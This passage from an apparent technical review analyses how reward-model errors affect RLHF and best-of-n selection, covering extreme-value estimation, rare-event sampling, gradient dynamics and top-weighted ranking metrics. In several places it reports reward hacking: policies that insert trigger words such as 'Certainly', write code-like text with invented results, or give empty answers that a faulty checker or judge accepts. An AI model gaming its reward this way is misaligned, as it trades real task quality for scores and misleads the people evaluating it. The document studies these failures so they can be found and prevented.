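Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia. The Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences were roughly normally distributed, as were Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

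Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so the paper also used a gradient-guided search to find sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the base model, Llama, but Llama would generate it with a probability of only about e^(−1340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. If the scores were heavy-tailed, a policy could gain much more for the same divergence.

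Light-tailed scores are evidence that the errors are light-tailed, but not that they are independent of quality. Gao and colleagues observed overoptimisation, which would not have happened if the errors were both light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are related, though they acknowledge that a better search might find heavier tails. If error and quality are related, the counterexample is closer to the practical problem than catastrophic Goodhart is.

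The shape of the score distribution also seems a poor warning sign. Gui and colleagues tested whether the spread of the top scores predicts where a cap on n would help, and it did worse than chance (0.355 versus 0.5). They also simulated errors from a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is technically heavy-tailed. Best-of-n was still improving at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually decline. No finite pool of outputs can rule out a decline at some larger n.

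### Estimating a tail from a sample

For a single prompt, it takes an average of 100 / 0.001 = 100,000 random draws to obtain 100 outputs from the best 0.1%, and about 117,000 draws for a 95% chance of obtaining that many. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the general rule that an event of probability μ turns up about once in 1/μ ordinary draws. Generating 100,000 outputs may be feasible, but someone still has to find the best hundred among them. Labeling 1,000 random pairs covers 2,000 outputs, of which an average of two belong to the best 0.1%. Only one random pair in a million contains two such outputs.

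Hydrologists and insurers have long faced a similar shortage of extreme observations, and extreme value theory offers them a way to extrapolate. In the peaks-over-threshold method, one picks a high threshold u and studies only the amounts by which observations exceed it. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, which *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026) uses to estimate how often an irrelevant document outscores the right one, states that for nearly all continuous distributions these excesses approach a single family of curves as u rises. The curves are the generalised Pareto distributions, and they give

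P(S > u + y) = P(S > u) · (1 + ξ·y/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here S is the score, σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ sets the shape of the tail. A positive ξ means a power-law tail, a negative ξ means scores have an upper limit, and at ξ = 0 the last factor becomes e^(−y/σ).

Small errors in estimating ξ cause large errors in the extrapolation. Suppose 100 of 2,000 scores are above the threshold. If the true ξ is 0, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.1, so estimates of −0.1 and 0.2 would both be unremarkable. With σ = 1, the estimated chance of scoring more than 6 points above the threshold is about 5 in a million if ξ is estimated as −0.1 and about 1 in 1,000 if it is estimated as 0.2.

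The Hill estimator is a simpler tool for power-law tails. It divides each of the k highest observations by the (k+1)th highest and averages the logarithms of these ratios:

ξ̂ = (1/k) · Σ log(S_i / S_(k+1)), summed over the k highest

where S_1 is the highest observation. If the three highest scores are 10, 8 and 5 and the fourth is 4, the estimate with k = 3 is 0.61. *Best-of-Tails* draws on this estimator to judge, for each prompt, how the scores cluster near their maximum, and selects outputs more or less cautiously as a result.

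Both methods require choosing how much of the data counts as the tail. A low threshold, or a large k, biases the estimate by including observations from the bulk of the distribution, where the formula doesn't hold. If the threshold is high, few observations remain and the estimate is noisy. The usual check is to plot the estimate against a range of thresholds and look for a stable stretch. Kwa and colleagues found no such stretch for Starling's scores on Llama's texts, so they found no evidence of a heavy tail.

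Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows how easily such estimates mislead. Zhou scored the toxicity of texts by four language models and found three results that a less careful analysis might have published:

- With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.
- Toxicity probabilities seemed to have very heavy tails, with ξ around 0.9 to 1.2. After Zhou converted them to log-odds, ξ was close to zero.
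- Two models differed clearly at one of five thresholds, but not at the other four.

Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ takes at least 1,570 observations above the threshold for each model. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, this requires about 31,400 prompts.

### Steering samples towards rare events

Instead of extrapolating, one can change how one draws the samples. Importance sampling draws from a distribution q that makes the rare event more common, then corrects for the change by weighting each sample:

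P(event under p) = average over draws from q of (p(x)/q(x)) · 1[event]

The last factor is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. Suppose an event has probability one in a million, and q makes every outcome in which it occurs 500,000 times more likely. The event then occurs in half the draws from q, and each of those draws has a weight of 1/500,000, so the weighted average is again one in a million.

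*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares methods for estimating how often a given token is a transformer's top choice when inputs come from a specified distribution. The transformers had one, two or four layers. The true probabilities, measured with 2^32 random inputs, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but each method could run the model only 2^16 times. The importance samplers reweighted inputs exponentially by how strongly each input favoured the target token, which is the same form as the optimum of KL-penalised training. They beat methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations, and both beat random sampling.

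Splitting estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If an event has probability one in a million, the algorithm can use six levels, the last of which is the event itself, with one in ten samples from each stage reaching the next level. At each level, it discards the samples that fall short, copies the survivors and varies the copies at random before continuing. Multiplying the six success rates gives the event's probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied splitting to the activations of small transformers. Splitting often beat the best earlier activation-based method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but lost when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

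*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for larger models that periodically moves the sampling budget towards partly written outputs that seem likely to end in the rare event. The method identifies these outputs from the model's internal representations, and it was more efficient than direct sampling on safety-related tasks.

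In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) returned to extrapolation. For each query, they measured the probability p that a model would respond with some harmful behaviour, and transformed it to ψ = −log(−log p). Using only the ten riskiest queries, they fitted a straight line between ψ and the logarithm of the share of queries with a higher ψ. They extended this line to forecast p for the riskiest query in a much larger set. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Because each forecast rests on ten values, it is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test set. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy.

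### From estimating extremes to ranking them

These methods estimate how likely or how large extreme values are, but a reward model has to rank individual outputs. Shuffling the ten highest scores among the ten texts that earned them would leave the Hill estimate and the fitted Pareto curve unchanged, even though best-of-n could then return a different text. An accurate estimate of the tail therefore doesn't help a reward model order the outputs within it.

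Extreme value methods also need a number for each observation, and a preference label gives only an order. Any rescaling of true quality that keeps the order fits the same preferences, but it can change the shape of the tail, as Zhou's conversion to log-odds did. The Bradley-Terry model does turn preferences into numerical scores, but the tail of those scores would partly reflect the model's assumptions.

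Reweighting carries over better. A developer who has judged random outputs from the reference policy can estimate the optimised policy's average quality by weighting each output by how much more or less often the optimised policy produces it than the reference policy does. The estimate becomes less reliable as optimisation increases. With uniform scores and β = 0.02, judging 1,000 reference outputs gives about as precise an estimate as judging 40 outputs from the optimised policy. With stronger optimisation, at β = 0.005, the equivalent number falls to about 10.

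Steered sampling can also find outputs to label, as long as the signal that guides the search does not also determine what counts as a success. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* separates the two, so its search signal need not rank every sample correctly. Wu and Hilton could check each hit automatically by seeing which token the model chose, but each check of true quality requires a label. A developer could steer the search with proxy scores and label what it finds. This would expose bad outputs that the reward model overrates but miss good outputs that it underrates. In the antibiotics example, the search would discard output A, the best answer, at the first level because A has the second-lowest score.

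## Which reward errors gradient training acts on

Training moves towards the exponentially weighted policy π* in many small gradient steps, and each step depends mainly on outputs that the policy already produces. Over a short run, reward errors on very rare outputs may therefore have little effect, while errors on common outputs can hinder the policy's improvement.

### The gradient rule

Policy gradient methods, the usual reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the average score. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number for each output, its log-weight, and produces the output with a probability proportional to e raised to that number. Let V be the average proxy score under the current policy. Differentiating V with respect to the log-weight of output y gives

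rate of change of y's log-weight = π(y) · (r(y) − V)

The second factor, the score minus the current average, is the output's advantage. An output gains weight only if it scores above average, and it gains in proportion to how often the policy produces it.

In the antibiotics example, the average proxy score is 1.48. Output I, a bad answer that makes up 6% of draws and scores 2.6, gains probability at an initial rate of 0.067. The fairly good answer D follows at 0.051. Output J has the highest score but makes up only 2% of draws, and it gains at 0.030.

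With a KL penalty, r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) replaces r(y) in the rule, and V becomes the average of that quantity. The changes then stop exactly when π equals π*, so the rule and the exponential formula agree on the destination. They say nothing similar about the journey. If only its own draws help it, an output with probability p and an advantage of about one needs on the order of 1/p units of training time to become common. (Training time here means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.)

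Language models don't have a separate number for each output. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, use a somewhat more realistic policy, in which each output has a feature vector φ(y) and its log-weight is the inner product of that vector with the policy's parameters. The rule becomes

rate of change of y's log-weight = Σ π(z) · (r(z) − V) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩, summed over all outputs z

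Raising or lowering the probability of one output now moves the probabilities of similar outputs in the same direction. If the feature vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other, only the term for y itself remains, which gives the simple rule again. The analysis covers a single prompt with exact gradients, very small steps and no KL penalty.

### Errors with little effect

Shang and colleagues use the rule to sort reward errors by their effect on true quality during training. An error is mostly harmless if it leaves an output's score below the policy's starting average. In this idealised training the average never falls, so the output's advantage stays negative and the policy keeps making it less likely. Whether output H in the antibiotics example scores 0.7 or 0.2 therefore hardly matters. Such an error is harmful if the output is the best one available, like A, because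 the policy then loses its best answer. It can also be harmful if the output shares features with high-scoring outputs, since training on those can make it more likely despite its own low score.

Errors on outputs that the starting policy almost never produces are also mostly harmless. Suppose that the proxy score equals true quality except on a set Z of outputs, where the largest error is Δ. Proposition 2 compares a policy trained on the proxy score with one trained on true quality. The two stay within a total variation distance of ε up to time T if

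π₀(Z) ≤ 2ε / (Δ · e^(10·B²·T))

where B is the length of the longest feature vector. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outputs.

The guarantee weakens very quickly as training continues. With B and Δ equal to 1 and ε at 0.05, it covers sets of up to 4.5 outputs in a million at T = 1, but only 2 in ten billion at T = 2. The bound describes a worst case, and with separate log-weights a rare output's probability grows much more slowly than the bound allows.

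Training can make a rare output more likely far sooner when that output shares features with others. If the antibiotics policy could adjust only how strongly it favours length, the one feature the reward model scores, every log-weight would rise in proportion to the output's length, however rare the output. J would therefore gain fastest instead of coming third. Training would pass through exactly the exponentially weighted policies that the formula for π* describes, with β falling along the way. Real language models presumably lie somewhere between this case and the one with separate log-weights. Rarity protects against a reward error only if the error is not part of a pattern that more common outputs also show.

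### Mediocre outputs that stall training

An output that is common and fairly good can absorb so much probability that the policy takes very long to find anything better. Theorem 1 of Shang and colleagues compares two training runs from the same start. The first run's reward is true quality, and the second's is the same except that one mediocre output, better than the starting average but worse than the best, gets the lowest reward. As the best output's starting probability p shrinks, the time needed to come close to that output's quality grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) in the first run and no faster than 1/p in the second. The gap can be arbitrarily large if p is small enough, so an error in the reward can speed up learning.

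The paper's simulation has five outputs. The best has a reward of 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and the other three −1. The mediocre output starts with a probability of 50% and the best with 5%, 10% or 15%, and the three bad outputs share the rest.

When the best output starts at 5% probability, the average reward starts at zero. The best output's log-weight rises at 0.05 · 1 = 0.05, and the mediocre output's at 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4, eight times as fast. Probability shifts to the mediocre output, and the best output's probability eventually falls to about 0.02%. By then the average reward is close to 0.8. The best output still has an advantage of about 0.2, but multiplied by that probability, it barely moves the log-weight.

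If the mediocre output gets a reward of −1 instead, the starting average is −0.9 and the best output is the only one above it. It gains weight from the first step, at a rate of 0.095. Solving the rule numerically for the same starting points gives the training time until average true quality reaches 0.9:

| Best output's starting share | Time with true rewards | Time with the mediocre output underrated |
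|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 34,000 | about 16 |
| 10% | about 1,100 | about 11 |
| 15% | about 140 | about 10 |

34,000 units of time would be 340,000 steps at the learning rate of 0.1 that Shang and colleagues used. The stall also occurs when the theorem's assumptions are far from met. With these rewards, the assumptions require the best output to start with a probability below about one in a million and the bad outputs to have between 4% and 8% of the probability.

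Whether a mediocre output slows the policy's progress towards the best one also depends on how similar the two are. If their features point in opposite directions, the delay is even longer, and the policy may never reach the best output. If their features are similar, learning the mediocre output helps the policy learn the best one, and underrating it could do harm. A competent but plain answer to a medical question may well be a step towards an excellent one, so it would be rash to underrate every mediocre output because of this theorem.

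The result depends only partly on the path that training takes. The formula for small errors implies that lowering a mediocre output's score also improves the exact optimum once the policy's average quality exceeds that output's.

Swapping true quality and proxy score in the theorem gives a second result, about poor outputs. Suppose the output with a proxy score of 0.8 really has a quality of −1. The best output still has the highest proxy score, so there is no reward hacking in the long run. But the policy stalls for at least as long as before, and meanwhile it produces an output as bad as the worst. Overrating a poor, common output can therefore do a lot of harm even when its proxy score is not close to the highest.

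### Testing the categories on real reward models

Ordinary ranking accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally. Shang and colleagues defined a harm-aware accuracy that does not count a mistake if the rejected output scores below the policy's average for that prompt, because training should make such an output less likely anyway. They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 public reward models and measured the improvement with a separate gold reward model.

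Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but its rank correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to comparisons between improbable outputs did not consistently help, so errors on those outputs were probably not the main reason accuracy predicted so poorly. All the measures did much worse on prompts from a standard benchmark than on the prompts used for training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise reports that a higher benchmark score did not necessarily produce a better policy.

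Harm-aware accuracy can rank a reward model closer to its actual performance than ordinary accuracy does, but it can also miss a severe failure. With Llama-3.2-1B as the policy, a reward model based on Gemma 2B had the lowest ordinary accuracy of the 13, at 77.8%, but produced the third-largest improvement. Harm-aware accuracy ranked it joint fourth. A reward model from the InternLM2 family ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly and was the best one for the language model OLMo-2-1B. However, it lowered Llama-3.2-1B's gold score by 1.9, while every other reward model raised it by 0.3 to 0.5. A GPT judge preferred the resulting policy's answers to the original model's less than 1% of the time. Harm-aware accuracy ranked this reward model joint eighth for Llama-3.2-1B and did not predict the collapse.

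Shang and colleagues also tested the effect of mediocre outputs in a task with checkable rules, where the language model Qwen3-1.7B had to follow two formatting instructions at once. One reward gave half credit for each instruction, and the other gave credit only for following both. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, half credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. In that setting, all-or-nothing credit taught the model both instructions in only about half the runs and neither in the other half. Partial credit may be the only signal available when a policy hardly ever gets everything right.

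### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

The gradient rule also implies that ranking outputs correctly isn't enough. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy produces, all the advantages are close to zero and the policy hardly moves, even if the reward model ranks the outputs correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for language models in general. It shows that the time training needs to raise average quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the proxy scores under the starting policy, averaged over prompts. Cutting V to an eighth doubles this lower bound.

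Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow, while a model that ranks nearly every pair wrong can still improve the policy quickly if it scores one excellent output much higher than everything else. The same reward model can also give widely varying scores to one policy's outputs and nearly equal scores to another's, so the best choice of reward model depends on the policy.

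Razin and colleagues tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, whose scores they put on the same scale. One reward model kept the gold model's ordering but compressed the differences, so it had perfect accuracy but a reward variance of only 0.11. It improved the policy much more slowly than reward models that had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 but ordered only 59% to 66% of the policy's own outputs correctly. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations are based on only a few reward models.

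For the first couple of passes, training on one of the inaccurate reward models even beat training on the gold score. But with longer training, the gold score under an inaccurate reward model levelled off sooner and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. A policy can train for longer before this happens if its reward model is more accurate, so longer runs need more accurate reward models.

Best-of-n has no such trade-off. It depends only on how the reward model ranks outputs, so a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best of the n outputs, as Razin and colleagues prove. Testing a reward model with best-of-n can therefore miss problems that appear in gradient training. In the experiments in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three kinds of reward model performed about equally well under best-of-n, but two quickly led to reward hacking when used to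 train the policy.

### Rare outputs in short and long training

Zhang and colleagues hold that accuracy among high-quality outputs determines performance, and their theorem supports this for strong optimisation. But high-quality outputs are rare under the starting policy, and by Proposition 2, errors on rare outputs hardly matter. The two results can both be right because Zhang and colleagues analyse the policy at the end of training, while Proposition 2 covers only the early part.

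The number of draws gives a rough idea of which applies. In the test with 13 reward models, training went through the prompts twice and drew four outputs each time, or eight per prompt. If the policy changes little between passes, an output from the best 1% appears for only about one prompt in 13, and a wrong score for such an output can directly affect the policy only where it appears. An output from the best tenth appears for 57% of prompts, so errors there affect training from the start. Rarity gives much less protection under best-of-n, which takes no gradient steps. If an output has a probability of 1% and the highest proxy score, best-of-100 returns it 63% of the time.

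Which reward errors matter also depends on the training objective. Ordinary policy gradient methods raise the average score. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an objective that instead raises the probability of exceeding each of many score thresholds, with more emphasis on rare, high-scoring outputs. Errors on rare outputs should matter earlier under such an objective, because it amplifies high-scoring outputs even when their scores are wrong.

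Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the role of frequency directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using arithmetic problems and an automatic checker in place of a reward model. They altered the checker to also accept any answer containing a certain word or phrase, and trained for 500 steps. When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy mostly put the word in front of sound reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off below normal. When the trigger was "python", the policy wrote code-like text with invented results. Final accuracy was 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", against 85.6% with a correct checker, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers (Gupta and Joshi, 2026).

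Across many three-token triggers, the outcome depended largely on how often the pattern appeared at the start and whether outputs containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Common patterns that went with wrong answers led to collapse. Rare patterns that went with wrong answers became rarer and did no harm, roughly in line with Proposition 2. But rare patterns that went with correct answers became more common as those answers did, until the checker accepted nearly everything and learning stalled. This is the effect of shared features again, so a developer can't dismiss an error just because the starting policy seldom triggers it.

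Wrongly rejecting good answers did much less damage. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, the policies got around the rule, and it only delayed their learning. This fits the idea that overrated outputs are the main danger, although *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) says its experiments do not show that wrongly accepting bad answers is intrinsically worse than wrongly rejecting good ones. However, if the reward model always scored the best answer below average, as with A, the policy would stop producing it.

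Natural errors show a similar range. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that accept some wrong solutions. It found a bounded average effect on held-out problems over 400 training steps with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and makes no claim about longer training or larger models. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language model judged answers to math problems, and 5 of 10 training runs collapsed. In most of the collapsed runs, the policy settled within about 170 steps on giving empty answers, which the judge accepted. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether the policy can reach and exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

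### Overrated outputs within the policy's reach

For gradient training, the most urgent labels are those that expose overrated outputs the policy already produces. A developer can easily find candidates by sampling from the current policy and discarding outputs with below-average proxy scores. Sampling accounts for the first factor in the gradient rule, because outputs the policy is more likely to produce appear more often. The cut-off removes outputs most of which training will make less likely anyway.

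In the antibiotics example, this leaves B, D, E, I and J, which together make up 49% of draws. Output I gains weight fastest and is one of the two worst answers, so it would be better to label D against I before D against J, even though J has the higher score. The comparison with J would come first for best-of-100, or for a policy that mainly learns to write longer answers, because J would then dominate.

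*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, policy updates that raise the proxy score also produce the outputs on which the reward model errs most, so training itself helps find those errors. Razin and colleagues found another reason to label the policy's own outputs. A reward model trained only on pairs of these outputs had twice the score variance of one trained only on pairs from other sources (0.63 against 0.31), and ranked the policy's outputs more accurately (66% against 59%). It was less accurate on outputs from other sources (63% against 76%), but the policy rarely produced those.

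The outputs worth labelling score above average and appear often, though their true quality can be low or middling. The stalling result is also a reason to include some excellent outputs, because a label that prefers a rare, excellent answer to a common, adequate one can widen the gap between their scores and so weaken the pull of the adequate one. Discarding everything with a below-average score would discard A, so it seems wise to label a few low-scoring outputs too.

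## Ranking metrics that weight the top of the list

Ordinary ranking accuracy weights a mistake between the two best outputs the same as one between the two worst. Search engine designers developed measures that give more weight to the top of a list, because users rarely look past the first page of results. The theory behind these measures supports labelling the best outputs, the outputs just below them, and bad outputs that score too high. In experiments with reward models, these measures have predicted the results of optimisation only slightly better than ordinary accuracy, if at all.

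### The measures and an example

Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) sorts the items by score, multiplies each item's grade by a weight for its position, and adds up the results:

DCG = c₁·y₁ + c₂·y₂ + … + c_m·y_m

Here y_i is the grade, or true quality, of the item in position i, and the weights c_i never increase down the list. Typically, c_i = 1/log₂(1 + i) for the first k positions and zero after that, so the first four weights are 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. Normalised DCG, or NDCG, divides the DCG by that of the perfect order, so the perfect order scores 1.

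Top-one accuracy is the share of prompts for which the highest-scored output is the best. Cossock and Zhang's *Statistical Analysis of Bayes Optimal Subset Ranking*, the longer version of a 2006 conference paper, treats it as a special case of DCG in which the top position's weight, c₁, is 1, every other weight is zero, and only the correct item has a grade above zero.

Accuracy at the top asks whether the right outputs reach the top, in any order. It follows from an error measure that Clémençon and Vayatis (2007), in *Ranking the Best Instances*, defined for items that are either good (Y = 1) or bad (Y = −1):

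accuracy at the top = 1 − P(Y · (s − q) < 0)

In this formula, s is an item's score and q is the cut-off that a chosen share u of all items exceed. An error is a good item below the cut-off or a bad item above it.

Suppose a prompt has six outputs, P, Q, R, S, T and U, with true qualities of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Model 1 reverses the order of the three worst outputs, and Model 2 puts S, a mediocre output, first. Both models rank the outputs correctly otherwise, so each misorders 3 of the 15 pairs.

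| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Order by score | P Q R U T S | S P Q R T U |
| Ranking accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| NDCG | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| NDCG, first three positions only | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Top-one accuracy | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy at the top (best three count as good, u = 1/2) | 100% | 67% |
| Average quality, best of two random outputs | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Quality, best of all six | 5 | 2 |

The models do about equally well with two draws, as expected from their equal ranking accuracy. With all six, Model 1 returns the best output, but Model 2 returns the fourth best.

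The top-heavy measures can also give conflicting results. A model that orders the outputs R, Q, P, S, T, U has the same ranking accuracy of 80%. Its accuracy at the top is perfect, but its top-one accuracy is zero and its NDCG is 0.90. NDCG also depends on the grades. Some search engines replace a grade g with 2^g − 1 to emphasise excellent results, which lowers Model 2's NDCG from 0.86 to 0.73. Preference labels supply an order but no grades, so a developer who wants to use NDCG has to choose the grades. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) repeats a warning from earlier work that no single ranking measure is best for every application.

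### Errors that cost gain at the top

Cossock and Zhang studied web search at Yahoo, where human editors graded pages and a learned function f predicted the grades. They asked how much DCG a search engine loses when it sorts pages by f instead of by their true expected grades. The simplest useful form of their answer is

lost DCG ≤ √(2 · Σ c_i²) · √(Σ (f(x_j) − true grade of x_j)²)

The last sum counts an error on the worst page as much as an error on the best one. This is unnecessary if only the first k positions matter, so their Theorem 4 refines the bound. It counts errors in full only for a set of items that includes the k best. Among the remaining items, only the most overrated one adds to the bound, and underrating them does not increase it.

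Even overrating an item adds nothing to the bound if the error is at most a fraction γ of the distance between the item's true grade and that of the k-th best item. A larger γ allows bigger errors but multiplies the bound by 1/(1 − γ). In the six-output example, with k = 3 and γ = 0.5, the reward model can overrate U by up to 1.5 points without adding to the bound, but S by only 0.5. Outputs just below the cut-off therefore need almost as much care as those above it, while a rough estimate of quality is enough for the worst outputs.

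An error on a bad item can even matter more than an error on a good one. Cossock and Zhang give an example with two good items of grade 1, a bad item of grade 0, and position weights of 2, 1 and 0. The loss is then at most

2 · |error on the bad item| + |error on one good item| + |error on the other good item|

and none of the three coefficients can be any smaller. If the bad item scores too high, it can push both good items down, whereas underrating a good item lets the bad one pass only that item. For a label budget, this favours checking whether bad outputs have high scores over refining the order of two outputs that are both good.

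The theorem assumes a fixed list. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n with a larger n effectively lengthen the list, making it more likely to contain an output whose score exceeds its allowance. The bound also concerns errors in predicted grades, which preference labels reveal only indirectly.

Cynthia Rudin's p-norm push, from 2006, is a training loss that targets overrated items. For each bad item, h is the number of good items that score no higher. The method minimises the sum of h^p over all bad items, using a smooth exponential function in place of the count. The sum is 3^p if one bad item outscores three good ones, and 3 if three bad items each outscore one good item. With p = 1 the two cases are equally bad, as they are for ranking accuracy, but with p = 4 the sums are 81 and 3.

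The p-norm push implies that labels should go to bad outputs near the top of the score range, but it can only reweight labels that already exist. If nobody has compared an overrated output with a better one, no value of p will reveal that it is overrated.

### Finding the best outputs and ordering them

Clémençon and Vayatis split the problem into finding the best items and putting them in order, then show that the two cannot be done separately. Suppose a developer measures ranking accuracy only among the outputs that a reward model scores highest. The model could do well on this test if its top outputs are easy to order, even if they are not the best ones. If its top two are P and U, in that order, it has ordered them correctly, even though U is the worst output of all.

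They propose a measure that covers both tasks. Ordinary AUC is the chance that a random good item outscores a random bad one. Their local version is

local AUC = P(a good item is above the cut-off) − P(a good item is above the cut-off, but a random bad item scores higher still)

A reward model loses points if good outputs fall below the cut-off, even if it ranks the outputs above the cut-off perfectly. Anyone who labels pairs only within the high-score region would miss this failure, as with output A in the antibiotics example.

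Clémençon and Vayatis also work out what it costs to put an item on the wrong side of the cut-off. If η is the chance that an item is good and η₀ is the value of η at the true cut-off, the extra error is

2 · E[|η − η₀| · 1(item is on the wrong side)]

where the last factor is 1 for a misplaced item and 0 otherwise. If the cut-off is at 60%, misplacing an item with a 90% chance of being good costs fifteen times as much as misplacing one with a 62% chance. The items that are hardest to place are therefore the cheapest to get wrong.

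How fast a ranking improves also depends on how many items lie near the cut-off. Clémençon and Vayatis prove that, in general, the extra error falls at least as fast as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of labelled items, so cutting the bound to a tenth takes 100 times as many labels. Under further conditions, including a limit on how many items lie near the cut-off, the rate improves to n^(−2/3), and the same reduction takes about 32 times as many.

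Active top-k ranking tries to find the k best items with few comparisons by choosing each comparison based on earlier results. A simple method compares every item with random rivals, stops testing an item once it is clearly in or out of the top k, and uses the remaining comparisons on the undecided items. After m comparisons, an item's estimated win rate has a standard error of at most 0.5/√m, so placing an item whose win rate differs from the cut-off by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² comparisons.

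Suppose there are 20 outputs, with win rates evenly spaced from 2.5% to 97.5%, and a developer wants the best two. The cut-off lies at 90%, halfway between the second and third outputs. By the 1/Δ² rule:

| Output | Distance from cut-off | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 7.5 points | about 180 |
| Second and third | 2.5 points | about 1,600 each |
| Fourth | 7.5 points | about 180 |
| Tenth | 37.5 points | about 7 |
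| All 20 together | | about 3,700 |

The second- and third-ranked outputs receive 86% of the comparisons, while the ten worst together receive less than 1%. Items near the cut-off therefore need more labels than the best items do.

But that total is for finding exactly the right two outputs, and confusing the second with the third does little harm. If the developer accepts mistakes within ten points of the cut-off, the total falls to about 570. It makes sense to label outputs near the cut-off, but not to keep labeling until they are all in the correct order, especially since labels on nearly equal outputs are noisy. These numbers also cover a single prompt and a fixed set of outputs. No developer would buy thousands of labels for one prompt, and a reward model needs far fewer per prompt because it generalizes from other prompts.

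### Picking one answer out of four

Several benchmarks now test whether a reward model can pick the right answer from a group. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, a reward model must score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so random guessing gets 25%. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs of answers.

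Malik and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of 113 reward models with their results in best-of-16 selection. A language model wrote 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, and each reward model chose one. Across the reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and average test result was 0.87.

This is strong evidence that the benchmark is useful for best-of-n, but weak evidence that its top-heaviness is the reason. Malik and colleagues found that other benchmarks also correlate well with best-of-n results. Also, the three rejected answers are usually wrong, off-topic or in breach of an instruction. The benchmark therefore measures whether a reward model keeps bad answers out of first place, and gives little information about whether it can tell an excellent answer from a good one.

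The benchmark was less informative about proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient algorithm. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of the reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped, because they came from a different base model than the policy. Choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee the best policy.

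Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, used groups of four differently. They had language models write four answers to the same question in different styles, then wrote a new prompt to suit each answer. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt was for a precise legal definition and another was for an explanation to use in a workshop with teenagers. Of the 24 reward models they tested, the best one in pairwise comparisons chose the better-suited answer 69.97% of the time, but scored the best-suited answer highest of the four only 49.16% of the time. A different model had the best result at picking one of four, 49.27%.

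Most of the gap between pairwise and top-one accuracy arises because the preferred answer must win three comparisons instead of one, though Zhou and Li interpret the gap as a sign that reward models struggle to select the best of several candidates. If a reward model won each comparison independently with a probability of 70%, it would win all three only 34% of the time. The comparisons are related, however, because they all involve the same preferred answer. If all scores have equal, normally distributed noise, 70% pairwise accuracy implies a top-one accuracy of about 47%, close to what Zhou and Li found.

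The two measures also rank the 11 reward models in Zhou and Li's main results in the same order. On this benchmark, top-one accuracy is a harder test but makes little difference to which reward model looks best. The answers differ in how well they fit the request, not in general quality, and Zhou and Li did not train any policies, so the results provide little evidence about the high tier.

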